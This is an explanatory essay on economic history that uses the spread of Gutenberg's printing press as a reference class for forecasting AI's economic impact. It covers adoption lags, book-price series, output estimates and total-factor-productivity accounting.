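# Using the diffusion of printing as a reference class for forecasting AI's economic impact

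## What would it mean to forecast AI from the history of printing?

Printing with movable type copies text by pressing inked metal letters onto paper. Johannes Gutenberg and his business partners developed it in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in some 200 European cities, according to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar. Historians rank it among the most revolutionary inventions in history, but economists have found its economic importance harder to judge, because estimates of productivity and income per person for the period show almost no sign of it.

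Writers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to printing, usually to convey that AI is important. A forecast instead takes measured quantities from the history of printing, such as the number of years between the first presses and faster city growth, and uses them as starting estimates for AI.

### What Gutenberg's workshop put together

Before Gutenberg, scribes copied most European books by hand. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives the economic historian Gregory Clark's estimate that a scribe could copy about 3,000 words of plain text a day. At that pace, each copy of a 90,000-word book took thirty working days. Europeans also stamped pages from carved wooden blocks, but each new page needed a new carving.

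Gutenberg combined several devices, some of them old. The most original was the hand mould, which let a worker cast metal letters one at a time, quickly and in large numbers. A compositor arranged the letters into lines and pages. Other workers coated the type with an oil-based ink and pressed paper against it in a wooden screw press, much like the presses then common in farming. After the print run they took the page apart and reused the letters. The metal alloy and the casting process were trade secrets. Dittmar notes that the first known manual on making type appeared only in 1540, so for decades the craft spread mainly through people who had learned it in Mainz or from someone trained there.

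Movable type itself was not new. *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998) dates Chinese baked-clay type to 1045 and Korean metal type to the thirteenth century. But written Chinese has thousands of characters, which made movable type impractical on a large scale, and Chinese inks were too watery for metal type.

Much of the work of printing a book comes before the first copy, so the average cost per copy falls as the print run grows. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for the LSE business blog, describe early printers as for-profit firms with large fixed costs. If F is the cost of setting the type and v is the cost of paper, ink and press work for each copy, then a run of n copies costs F/n + v per copy. A scribe has no such fixed cost, so every manuscript copy costs about as much as the first.

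In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per quinterno (a gathering of five folded sheets) to set up and print a translation of Plato's dialogues, and produced 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin per quinterno for a single copy. If we treat the printer's whole charge as fixed, printing breaks even with the scribe at three copies. At 200 copies, the print run of Gutenberg's Bible, the charge per quinterno comes to 0.015 florins a copy, and at 1,025 copies to 0.003, about 340 times less than the scribe's. Most of that saving comes within the first few hundred copies. The comparison covers only the charge for copying. The prices of finished books fell much less, roughly fivefold in the Netherlands by 1550, according to one estimate that AI Impacts cites.

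### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help predict its outcome. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in a 1979 paper, *Intuitive Prediction*. They observed that people forecasting a project tend to reason from its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called this the inside view, and called forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view.

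Kahneman's favourite illustration was a failure of his own. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision making. The members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had fared.

1. Choose the class. Here it is teams that set out to write a new school course from nothing.
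2. Collect the outcomes. The expert recalled that about 40% of the teams never finished, and that the rest took seven to ten years.
3. Place the new case in the distribution. The expert rated this team slightly below average, which points to the slower end of the range, or to giving up.
4. Adjust for what is known about the case, but only as far as such knowledge has proved reliable. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is: forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average), where r runs from 0 (the forecaster's own estimate is worthless) to 1 (it is perfect).

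Suppose we take 8.5 years as the average for teams that finished, two years as the team's own estimate, and 0.2 as an illustrative value of r. The forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years, compared with the eight years the team took.

Choosing the reference class is harder than the arithmetic, because no rule determines which cases are similar enough. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* uses the great economic transitions. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and the essay extrapolates from this shortening trend to guess that a transition to AI will take decades. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, also looks to history but concedes that this is "somewhat odd", because a transformative technology is by definition new.

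Another problem is that printing is a single invention, so it provides one outcome rather than a distribution. A forecaster can add other technologies to the class or treat each city as a case, since Dittmar's data cover more than 1,000 historic cities, most of which had no press by 1500. The distribution across cities would show how differently places fared with the same technology, but not how much effects vary from one technology to another.

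### What a forecaster could borrow

Three separate quantities are on offer, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The first is speed of adoption. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across places, firms or people, and an adoption lag is the time from its invention to its use in a given place or by a given share of users. Neither measures intensity of use, which is how much an adopter does with the technology. A town with one struggling press and a town with twenty busy ones both count as adopters.

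The size of the effect depends on what one measures. Dittmar measures city population and finds that early adoption of the press was associated with a growth advantage of 21 percentage points between 1500 and 1600, when the average city grew by 30%. Economists often state such gaps in log points, which are differences in natural logarithms. An advantage of 0.19 log points means a ratio of e^0.19, or 1.21, which is 21% more. Log points are convenient because they can be added. A rise of 0.19 log points followed by an equal fall returns a city to its original size, whereas a 21% rise followed by a 21% fall leaves it more than 4% smaller. For small changes, log points and percentages are nearly the same, so 0.02 log points is about 2%.

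Another quantity is the impact lag, the time from invention to a specified, measurable economic effect. It can be far longer than the adoption lag. Dewar writes that the press had spread throughout Europe by 1500, but that its important effects were not clear for more than a century. Someone who judged printing in 1500 by the number of presses would have been right about the first quantity but learned little about the other two.

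Economists usually measure a technology's effect on a whole economy by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. They cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital (machines and buildings) by 3% and its hours of work by 1.5%. If capital accounts for a third of costs and labour for two thirds, each contributes 1% to the growth of combined inputs, for a total of 2%. The remaining 1% of output growth is growth in TFP. Labour productivity is a simpler measure. It is output per hour of work, and it rises when workers get more machines, even if TFP does not change.

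New technologies sometimes fail to appear in either figure. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which became known as the productivity paradox. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts that the surge arrived in the late 1990s. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at about fifty years, counting from the late 1940s, when engineers already had the transistor and the basics of computer design. Dittmar calls the missing effect of printing an analogous puzzle. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, now says much the same of AI, which he finds "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026).

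An absence of this kind has several possible explanations. The technology may matter little, or its benefits may come late. Fortune describes a J-curve, in which heavy early investment hides the first gains and productivity takes off only afterwards. Some benefits are also never measured. In *Innovation at the Speed of AI*, US Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) gave the example of Google Maps, which helps a sightseer find the way in a foreign city without adding to measured output.

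### Who has made the comparison, and what they inferred

Dewar's paper for the American research organisation RAND is an early and unusually thorough attempt to forecast the effects of networked computers from the history of printing. Dewar argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium, that computer networks were the first true many-to-many medium, and that nothing in between was as dramatic. Dewar inferred that networks would bring changes on the scale of the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, most of them unintended, which would take decades to become fully visible. Dewar also concluded that governments should leave the Internet unregulated, because countries that suppressed printing fell behind.

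Dewar called all this "speculation of the highest order", which is a fair description of the paper's claims about timing. The paper shortens printing's timescale of a century or more to "decades" for the Internet on the grounds that things happen faster now, but it doesn't calculate how much faster. A forecaster needs to justify that step more than any other.

In 2025 two governors of the Federal Reserve compared AI to the printing press but expected its effects to arrive at different speeds. In July, Cook (2025), in *AI*, grouped AI with printing and electric power as general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Cook expected "an extended period of learning by doing". In October, Waller said that Gutenberg had taken power over the written word away from the Catholic Church, that AI would likewise take power from experts,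 and that both the disruption and the benefits would come sooner than in earlier waves of innovation. Neither speech used a number from the history of printing. Waller based the forecast of faster change on how long much later products took to become widespread, which was about 20 years for personal computers, 12 for the internet and six for smartphones.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, take the slower view. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, they list printing among general-purpose technologies ranging from the domestication of plants to the internet. They find that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, shares the features of these technologies, and they warn that economies have historically absorbed them slowly. They date printing's initial impact to the fifteenth century, which fits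 the spread of presses better than any effect on growth that economists have measured. In their 2026 article, they add more narrowly that AI may speed up invention, as the press and the word processor did, if it saves researchers time on writing even after they have checked and edited its drafts, but they leave open whether it does.

The slow forecasts and the sweeping ones conflict less than they seem to, because a change can be both large and delayed. Dewar expected enormous change after a long wait. Cook and Waller disagree about the delay. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, address only the size of the change. They class AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies as ways of using information that other people have gathered, and say it is too early to know whether the consequences will be as great. They add that institutions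 such as editors, peer review and libel law developed to temper the effects of print, and that this took sustained effort.

Several of these arguments also rest on different properties of the press. Dewar relies on its reach, Waller on its blow to established authority, and Baily and colleagues on its use to researchers. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to this looseness. They ask whether the analogy is about the scale of dissemination, the disruption of authority or the speed of cultural change, since each implies a different lesson. They also separate consequences that follow from a mechanism from those that depend on circumstances. A press makes thousands of identical copies wherever it stands, but it split the Catholic Church only where translators and sympathetic princes were also at work. The same distinction applies to economic forecasts. The machine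 itself made copying cheap, but faster city growth may have depended on conditions particular to sixteenth-century Europe, so a forecaster who expects similar growth from AI has to argue that equivalent conditions exist today.

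## How fast did printing spread, and how much cheaper did books become?

By 1500, fifty years after Gutenberg's invention, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reached that count by combining three sources. The largest is the Incunabula Short Title Catalogue (ISTC), a British Library database of books printed in Europe before 1501, which lists 196 of the cities as places of printing. The other nine come from two histories of the book trade. These cities had presses, but no catalogued book from them survives.

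Fifteenth-century printing is unusually well documented. The *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue (ISTC)*, from the European research library consortium CERL, recorded 30,518 editions as of August 2016, including some that cataloguers had wrongly assigned to the fifteenth century. The University of Oxford's *The spread of printing in Europe, 1455-1500* counts about 450,000 surviving copies in some 4,000 libraries and notes that no later period has a complete catalogue.

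Cities that had a press by 1500 got their first one in 1476 on average, about 26 years after 1450. That average leaves out every city that got its first press after 1500, so it could not exceed fifty years. Nearly nine in ten historic cities still had no press in 1500, so the typical city waited longer than fifty years.

Printing spread slowly at first, because until about 1460 only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and then it sped up. Van Zanden (2005), in *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie*, puts the number of towns with presses at about 100 in 1480 and 236 in 1500. Starting from one town in 1450, the number grew by about 17% a year until 1480 and about 4% a year over the next twenty years. Van Zanden's total for 1500 is higher than Dittmar's, probably because Dittmar counts only places on a standard list of historic cities, which leaves out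 most monasteries with presses and treats Westminster as part of London.

### Why the same record looks slow or fast

The 205 cities are 11% of the 1,811 historic cities in Dittmar's table. That share is low partly because the table includes every city that reached 5,000 inhabitants at any time between 1000 and 1800, and many of these were still small in 1500. Historians have population figures for only 631 European cities in 1500, compared with 2,113 in 1800.

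Dittmar also compares 454 cities whose populations are known for both 1500 and 1600. Presses existed in 135 of them (30%). These cities averaged about 23,500 inhabitants, compared with 7,200 for the rest, and held 58% of the group's population.

| What one counts | Share with a press by 1500 |
|---|---|
| All historic cities (205 of 1,811) | 11% |
| Cities with known populations (135 of 454) | 30% |
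| Inhabitants of those 454 cities (3.2 of 5.5 million) | 58% |
| The 100 largest cities | 60% |

The choice of measure can change the ranking of countries too. Switzerland had the highest share of cities with a press, at 21% (4 of 19), followed by Denmark at 20%, the Netherlands at 18%, Germany at 16%, Italy at 14%, France at 11% and Spain at 9%. England had the lowest share, at 2% (3 of 165), but among English cities with known populations, the two with presses held a quarter of the inhabitants. Italy had the most cities with a press, 56, ahead of Germany with 40.

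A comparison with a later technology has to use the same kind of measure for both. A share of firms should be compared with the 11% or the 30%, and a share of employment with the 58%. None of the three printing percentages covers the countryside, where most Europeans lived.

They also don't measure how much each city printed. Dittmar has population figures for 202 cities in every century from 1300 to 1800. By 1500 those cities had produced an average of 102 editions per 10,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 377. A spread that much larger than the average means that a few cities printed heavily while most printed little or nothing.

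### What set the pace

Van Zanden argues that literate townspeople already formed a market for expensive handwritten books, and that printing spread quickly because printers could supply this market more cheaply. Demand was therefore not the main obstacle, yet 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities, including Marseilles, Bordeaux, Dublin and Lille, had no press in 1500.

The scarcest input was know-how. Almost all the printers who opened presses across Europe before 1500 were Germans. Type metal had to be hard but not brittle and had to keep its shape as it cooled, which took a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take apart a press and remove the pieces before the heirs could get them. The secrecy lasted until Biringuccio's manual, *Pirotechnia*, appeared in 1540.

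Gutenberg may not have finished the invention. Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of different versions of each letter in a papal document Gutenberg printed in 1456. Letters cast from the same mould should have matched. Other printers may have worked out how to mass-produce type later, in which case a lag counted from 1450 is slightly too long.

Printers took the craft with them when they moved, so cities near Mainz got presses sooner. In Dittmar's statistical model, which allows for city size, access to water and several other traits, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowers its chance of having a press by 1500 by about four percentage points (the coefficient on the natural logarithm of distance is −0.06, and 0.06 × ln 2 ≈ 0.04).

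Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those closer to Mainz were no longer more likely to get one. Dittmar attributes this to printing no longer being a trade secret. Another explanation is that the best sites near Mainz already had presses, so the comparison excludes them.

Money was the other large barrier. In the early 1500s the equipment for a press cost 250 to 600 livres. A livre was worth 18.7 grams of silver and a Paris craftsman earned 4.4 grams a day, so the equipment cost about 1,060 to 2,550 days' pay, or roughly four to ten years' wages at 260 working days a year. Printers also had to buy paper, which van Zanden estimates often made up about half the cost of producing a book. They had to pay for all this before they sold a copy, so most needed a backer. Merchants were the main lenders because banking systems were only beginning to form.

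Finding a backer took luck, and some early printers wandered from town to town in search of one. In other places, buyers sought out the printers. Two professors at the Sorbonne, for example, started the first press in Paris as a non-commercial venture. A city's commercial importance did not reliably attract printers. Seaports were centres of trade and finance, but in Dittmar's group of 202 cities, 36% of seaports had a press by 1500, compared with 43% of other cities. Printers who had a profitable shop had little reason to move.

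Printers also needed suitable ink, skilled press workers and a steady supply of paper, and a failure in any of these could ruin the product. Paper was already available because mills had operated in Italy and Spain for centuries and had spread through Germany between 1390 and 1450. Dittmar finds no significant link between having a mill nearby and getting a press. Printing later made the paper industry much larger.

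Regulation hardly slowed the early spread of printing. Printing was a new occupation, so existing guild rules did not cover it, and neither governments nor the Church restricted entry in the first decades. The record to 1500 therefore shows how fast a nearly unregulated technology spread when skilled people had to carry it from place to place and find investors when they arrived.

### The spread after 1500

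The number of printing cities grew far more slowly in the sixteenth century. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, assembled records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. An increase from 205 cities in 1500 to roughly 300 in 1600 implies growth of about 0.4% a year. This rate is rough, because the two counts come from different studies, which may define a printing city differently.

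Printing took a long time to reach some cities, even in Germany, where it began. Among German cities that got their first press between 1517 and 1700, the average date was 1591, about 140 years after the invention.

Most of the later growth came from increased output in places that already had printing. Van Zanden estimates, leaving out several smaller countries, that European printers issued fewer than 1,000 editions a year in 1480, about 2,000 in 1500, at least 5,000 in 1600, more than 10,000 in 1700 and about 20,000 in 1800. Annual editions in 1600 were thus at least two and a half times the 1500 level, while the number of printing cities had grown by about half.

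Use of printing continued to differ widely between countries. Marginal Revolution's *(Dutch) Pioneers of Capitalism* (2022) quotes the historians Maarten Prak and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who estimate that the Netherlands printed more than twice the European average before 1500. After 1585, its output per person rose to three to more than four times the average. Output could also fall, as it did in Germany, where presses printed about 80% less during the Thirty Years War (1618–48).

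### How far did book prices fall?

Economic historians have built several series of book prices. They cover different places and periods, so the simplest way to compare them is to convert each into an annual rate:

annual fall = 1 − (final price ÷ starting price)^(1 ÷ number of years)

A price that falls by two-thirds in 50 years ends at a third of its starting level. One third to the power of 1/50 is 0.978, so the price falls by about 2.2% a year on average.

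The table's Dutch figures come from van Zanden and the English ones from Gregory Clark, both as Dittmar (2011) summarises them. The last two rows use the annual rates from Dittmar and Seabold's article for LSE, which draws on prices in archives. They report that the fall lasted more than a hundred years, and the table shows the total fall over exactly a hundred.

| Price series | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
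|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1450–1500 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Netherlands | 1500–1800 | 50% | 0.2% |
| England | 1450–1530 | 75% | 1.7% |
| England | 1530 to late 1700s | roughly none | about 0% |
| European archives, raw prices | first 100 years | 91% | 2.4% |
| European archives, adjusted for quality | first 100 years | 82% | 1.7% |

The estimates agree fairly well for the first fifty years. A decline of 2.4% a year would cut prices by 70% over that time, and a decline of 1.7% a year would cut them by 58%. The Dutch figure of two-thirds lies between the two. The estimates disagree about later prices. In England prices levelled off after 1530, and in the Netherlands they fell only from about a third of the original price in 1500 to a sixth in 1800. At Dittmar and Seabold's rates, prices would have fallen by another 58% to 70% between 1500 and 1550 alone.

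Part of the gap comes from changes over time in the books printers sold, including their content, formatting, illustrations and use of coloured ink. Dittmar and Seabold's adjustment for these features lowers the annual price fall from 2.4% to 1.7%, so nearly a third of the raw decline came from changes in what people bought. The adjusted figure is better for forecasting because it is closer to the change in price of the same book over time. It is also close to the 1.8% annual fall implied by the fivefold Dutch price decline that AI Impacts cites, which began in 1460.

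The Dutch figures also depend partly on a model. In the 2005 article, van Zanden used Dutch wages and paper prices to simulate the cost of producing a book, allowing for larger print runs and printers' growing experience. The simulated cost fell by 50% to 60% between 1475 and 1495, or 3.4% to 4.5% a year, while the reliable prices that survive fell by as much as 70%. Much of the half-century's decline therefore came within about twenty years, once many printers were competing.

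The English series has a different weakness, because its starting point rests on only 32 price quotes from before 1450. Clark (2004) found them for *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous*, a study of the cost of living of better-off English consumers. The quotes vary widely from decade to decade, because a price with no reliable description of the book could refer to a small plain volume or a large decorated one. Dittmar's summary of the series is also inconsistent, since the same note reports that prices fell by 75%, which would leave them at a quarter of their old level, and that they settled at a third. If a third is right, prices fell by 1.4% a year to 1530.

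Books may really have cost more in some places than in others. Prices fell faster where more printers competed, and only three English cities had presses by 1500. Transport also added to the cost. Contracts from the late 1500s allowed a 20% higher price for books carried about 360 km. Ammannati (2018) warns in *Book prices and monetary issues in Renaissance Europe* that comparing prices across borders is harder than following one market over time, because books circulated between regions with different currencies and levels of competition.

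All these series mix two changes, the switch from manuscript to print and the later fall in the price of printed books. The first was abrupt. Van Zanden cites an estimate that in 1470 a printed text cost 50% to 80% less than a handwritten copy. A nineteenth-century history of book prices on LitRes quotes a bishop who wrote to Pope Paul II in 1467 that works that had cost at least 100 gulden a few years earlier now sold in Rome for 20. That is a fall of at least 80%, but one bishop's remark is weak evidence for a whole market. Dittmar and Seabold stress the second change, a steady decline in the price of printed books that lasted more than a century.

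Even an 80% fall in book prices is far smaller than the fall in the cost of copying. For copying, the Ripoli Press charged about 340 times less per copy than a scribe. Book prices fell less because printed books still needed paper. Suppose, for illustration, that copying made up 80% of the cost of a manuscript and materials made up 20%. If copying became 340 times cheaper and materials cost the same as before, the total would fall from 100 to about 20.2. Almost all of that is materials, so further savings in copying would hardly reduce it. Prices could keep falling only because paper also became cheaper, as mills grew to meet printers' demand.

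English book prices had also dropped around 1350, probably because paper-making spread and paper replaced parchment, an explanation AI Impacts attributes to the economist Timothy Irwin. The fall after 1450 looks like a sharp break from the century before Gutenberg, but it could be part of a longer decline if the trend is measured from before 1350. The 32 available prices are too few to tell.

A price index also doesn't show how affordable books became, which depends on wages. AI Impacts cites another estimate that compares the wage of someone who produced copies with the price of a standard book. The ratio of wage to price rose twentyfold in the first 200 years after printing was invented, or about 1.5% a year.

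### How many books did printers produce?

The standard estimates of output come from *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009). The table uses its totals for Western Europe, as transcribed in Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*. Each yearly average is the total for a period divided by the number of years in it, counting the first period from 1454.

| Century | Manuscripts (millions) | Printed books (millions) | Printed books per year (millions) |
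|---|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 | – | – |
| 15th | 5.0 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| 16th | – | 217 | 2.2 |
| 17th | – | 532 | 5.3 |
| 18th | – | 984 | 9.8 |

In less than fifty years, printers produced more than twice as many books as scribes did in the whole fifteenth century. In an average year of the sixteenth century, they produced nearly as many as scribes had in the entire fourteenth century.

Nobody counted these books at the time, so Buringh and Van Zanden estimated output by multiplying the number of titles in library catalogues by an assumed print run. They assumed an average of 100 copies in the 1450s, 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. About 2,000 editions in 1500, at 500 copies each, would make a million books that year. In 1800, 20,000 editions at 1,000 copies each would make 20 million. Of that twentyfold growth, a factor of ten comes from the catalogues and a factor of two from the assumed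 print runs.

The totals also depend on what counts as a title. In Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*, a new edition of the Bible counts as a new title, but an exact reprint does not. A printer who reprinted the same text for years would add only one title to the total. A book must have more than 49 pages, and anything shorter is a pamphlet. Buringh and Van Zanden describe their figures as low estimates. Their average print runs are cautious, since some bibles, prayer books and school books ran to more than 100,000 copies, and they made no allowance for books that have vanished without trace.

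Most books printed in the fifteenth century have been lost. If the roughly 30,000 known editions averaged 500 copies each, printers produced 15 million books, of which some 450,000, or 3%, survive. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) reports a similar calculation by the historian Uwe Neddermeyer, who concluded that at least 95% of incunabula have been lost. The historians Jonathan Green, Frank McIntyre and Paul Needham noticed that many editions survive in only one copy, so many others must have disappeared completely. Including those lost editions raises the estimate of books printed in the fifteenth century above 20 million, at least 60% more than Buringh and Van Zanden's figure.

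Lost books make all the totals too low, and because survival was uneven, they may also distort the growth rates. The growth rates would still be right if every period had lost the same proportion of its books. Large, expensive books are better recorded than pamphlets, price lists and other short items, which made up a large part of what printers sold and which Dittmar treats as unmeasured. Bruni and Pettegree's *Lost Books* brings together specialists' methods for reconstructing the missing part of early printing.

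The figures for manuscripts are even less reliable. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated them from a sample of surviving manuscripts, with many corrections for regions and periods that the sample covers poorly. AI Impacts considers the result "extremely non-robust". The true ratio of printed books to manuscripts could therefore be much higher or lower than estimated, but no plausible correction would remove the increase after 1500.

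### Did the growth of output jump?

AI Impacts used these estimates to check whether the press caused a sudden jump in book production. For each date, it totalled the manuscripts and printed books produced in the previous hundred years, then fitted one exponential trend up to 1500 and another afterwards. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43, so annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%. The study's summary wrongly dates the press to 1492 (the main text gives 1439), but this doesn't affect the calculation, which divides the series at 1500.

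The data can show that growth was faster after 1500 than before, but not when it sped up, because they have only one point per century up to 1500 and one per half-century after that. Our World in Data's *Production of printed books per half century* (2026) has only seven dates from 1450 to 1800. If presses had jumped to 280,000 books a year in 1455 and stayed at that level until 1500, they would have produced 12.6 million books. A steady rise from almost none in 1455 to 560,000 a year by 1500 would give the same total, so the graph would show the same point with or without a sudden jump.

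AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. This method gives jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. The same method also gives jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. AI Impacts cautions that a hundred-year jump in data with one point per century may not have been noticeable from one year to the next.

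The ISTC gives finer dates because it lists the year of most editions. Van Zanden finds that printing grew about 20% a year, from the first printed book around 1455 to nearly 2,000 editions in 1497. That rate overstates the growth of total book production, since many printed books replaced ones that scribes would otherwise have copied. There is no matching yearly count of manuscripts to correct for this.

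Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the rise in book production after 1450 to higher literacy as well as lower prices. Before the press, the numbers of universities and monasteries and the share of people living in towns explain almost 60% of the variation in book production per person, so some growth would have continued without printing.

The doubling time of 43 years is also an average over three centuries in which growth slowed. The totals in the table imply that output doubled about every 28 years between the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, every 78 years between the sixteenth and seventeenth, and every 113 years between the seventeenth and eighteenth. By the end, production was growing no faster than AI Impacts' trend for the age of manuscripts, though printers were making nearly 200 times as many books a year as scribes had in the fifteenth century.

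## Why is printing missing from the productivity figures?

Even after this growth, Europeans spent very little of their income on books. Gregory Clark argued in *The Secret History of the Industrial Revolution* (2001) that this limited printing's effect on the whole economy, because cheaper books could help only in proportion to what people spent on them. Dittmar reports that Clark called this effect "unmeasurably small". Clark also argued that demand for books was not very sensitive to price. If prices fall and people buy only a few more books, total spending shrinks, so each further improvement in printing matters less than the one before.

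Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, thinks more highly of the press but agrees about the size of its effect. By Dittmar's account, Mokyr argued in 2005 that few inventions had done as much to lower the cost of finding existing knowledge, on which new inventions depend, but that the aggregate effects were small. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (2020), Mokyr extends this judgement to all inventions before the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain around 1760. He writes that the press put scribes out of work, but that innovation in those centuries "was not powerful enough to make much of a dent" in the very low rates of growth.

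### From one industry to the whole economy

The reasoning rests on a short formula, which Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, a set of lecture notes, sets out for students:

growth in aggregate TFP = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the economy × growth in the industry's TFP)

Economists call the general version Hulten's theorem. It holds for small changes in an economy where competitive markets already put labour and capital to their best use. When industries sell to one another, the correct share is an industry's total sales divided by GDP, because cheaper steel also lowers the cost of making ploughs. Most books went to readers rather than to other industries, so their share of spending is a good enough approximation.

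Prices reveal an industry's own productivity growth. If a workshop's costs for labour, capital and land rise by 5% a year and the price of its product rises by only 2%, its productivity is growing by 3%. Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, after allowing for inflation. If printers' wages and other costs kept pace with prices in general, productivity in making books rose by ln 3, or 1.10 log points. Now suppose that books accounted for 0.1% of all spending:

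0.001 × 1.10 = 0.0011, or 0.11%

An economy that produced 100,000 florins' worth of goods in 1450 would have produced about 110 florins more in 1500 because of cheaper books. That gain averages 0.002% a year.

This result is tiny because printing was a small industry, not because it progressed slowly. Its gain of 1.10 log points in fifty years is 2.2% a year. According to Clark's notes, productivity in British spinning and weaving grew only slightly faster, at 2.5% a year between 1760 and 1860. But textiles employed 11% of the workforce by the end of that period and contributed 0.22 percentage points of the economy's 0.55% annual TFP growth.

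Steam power contributed almost as little as printing in this kind of calculation. Productivity in iron, steel, steam engines and railways together grew by 2.7% a year, but these industries employed only 1.5% of workers, so they added 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth across the economy. Agricultural productivity grew by only 0.64% a year but added 0.16 points, because agriculture made up at least a quarter of the economy on average.

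### How much did people spend on books?

Nobody recorded Europe's total spending on books in 1500, so the 0.1% figure needs checking. The catalogues and assumed print runs imply that printers produced about a million books that year. We can estimate the price from a shipment recorded in the archives of the Ruiz family of merchants, which Dittmar cites. The family paid the equivalent of 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages to insure and transport 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, or about 1.4 days' wages per book. If transport added a fifth to the price, as in the French contracts of the late 1500s, a book cost about seven days' wages, and a million books cost about seven million days' wages.

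Suppose Western Europe had 70 million people and the average income per person, children included, was 100 days of a craftsman's pay. Total income would be seven billion days' pay, and spending on books would be 0.1% of that.

Every number in this estimate could be badly wrong. The journey to Spain probably added more than a fifth to the price, so the books themselves would have been cheaper. Counting lost editions and pamphlets would raise total spending. If the share is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, it lies between 0.03% and 0.3%, and the gain in aggregate TFP lies between 0.04% and 0.33%.

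The same figures cast doubt on Clark's point about demand. Scribes in Western Europe produced an average of about 50,000 books a year in the fifteenth century. Printers in 1500 produced about twenty times as many, at a third of the price, so total spending on books had risen nearly sevenfold. Growing literacy explains some of that increase, but such a large rise would be unlikely if buyers had barely responded to price.

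Accounting for the rise in spending lowers the estimated gain, though, because it implies that books took only about 0.015% of income in 1450. Averaging that share with the later one gives 0.058%, which cuts the estimated gain from 0.11% to 0.06%. Extending the period doesn't make the annual gain much larger. Even if books had taken 1% of spending from 1500 to 1800, while their price halved as it did in the Netherlands, they would have added 0.7% to productivity over three centuries, or again about 0.002% a year.

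### How well can anyone measure growth before 1800?

In *Review Essay*, a discussion of Mokyr's history of the British economy, Clark (2012) estimates that efficiency worldwide grew by 0.02% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.045% a year between 1500 and 1750. The second rate adds up to about 12% over 250 years. In England between 1760 and 1860, efficiency grew by about 0.5% a year, or about 65% over the century.

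By this standard, the direct gain from printing equals about a ninth of world efficiency growth before 1500. Books would have had to make up about 0.9% of spending to account for all of that growth over those fifty years, and about 23% to produce growth at the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

Nobody in 1500 collected the statistics that economists use to calculate TFP today, so economic historians infer it from wages, rents and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from the fact that England's supply of land was fixed. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall. In the simplest version of their model:

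log wage = constant + log TFP − α × log population

Here α measures how strongly wages respond to population. The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it killed a large part of the population in 1348 for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by about 62% (a factor of 2^0.70). Any larger rise would suggest higher productivity.

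England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered, while wages rose and then fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed, even though England had had printing for a century and a half. Over the following decades, population and wages rose together, which could happen only if productivity was growing.

The table gives yearly rates, converted from the per-decade rates in the fuller model, which also allows for capital. If the model is right, each range has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

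| Place and period | TFP growth per year | 95% range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1000–1500 | 0.02% | – | Clark |
| World, 1500–1750 | 0.045% | – | Clark |
| England, 1250–1600 | 0% | −0.1% to 0.1% | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| England, 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| England, 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.8% | Bouscasse and colleagues |

Printing's direct contribution of 0.002% a year is too small to detect in these figures. An effect forty times as large would still fit within the range for England before 1600. That range is for average growth since 1250, so a temporary rise in growth in the decades after 1450 could have been even larger and gone undetected.

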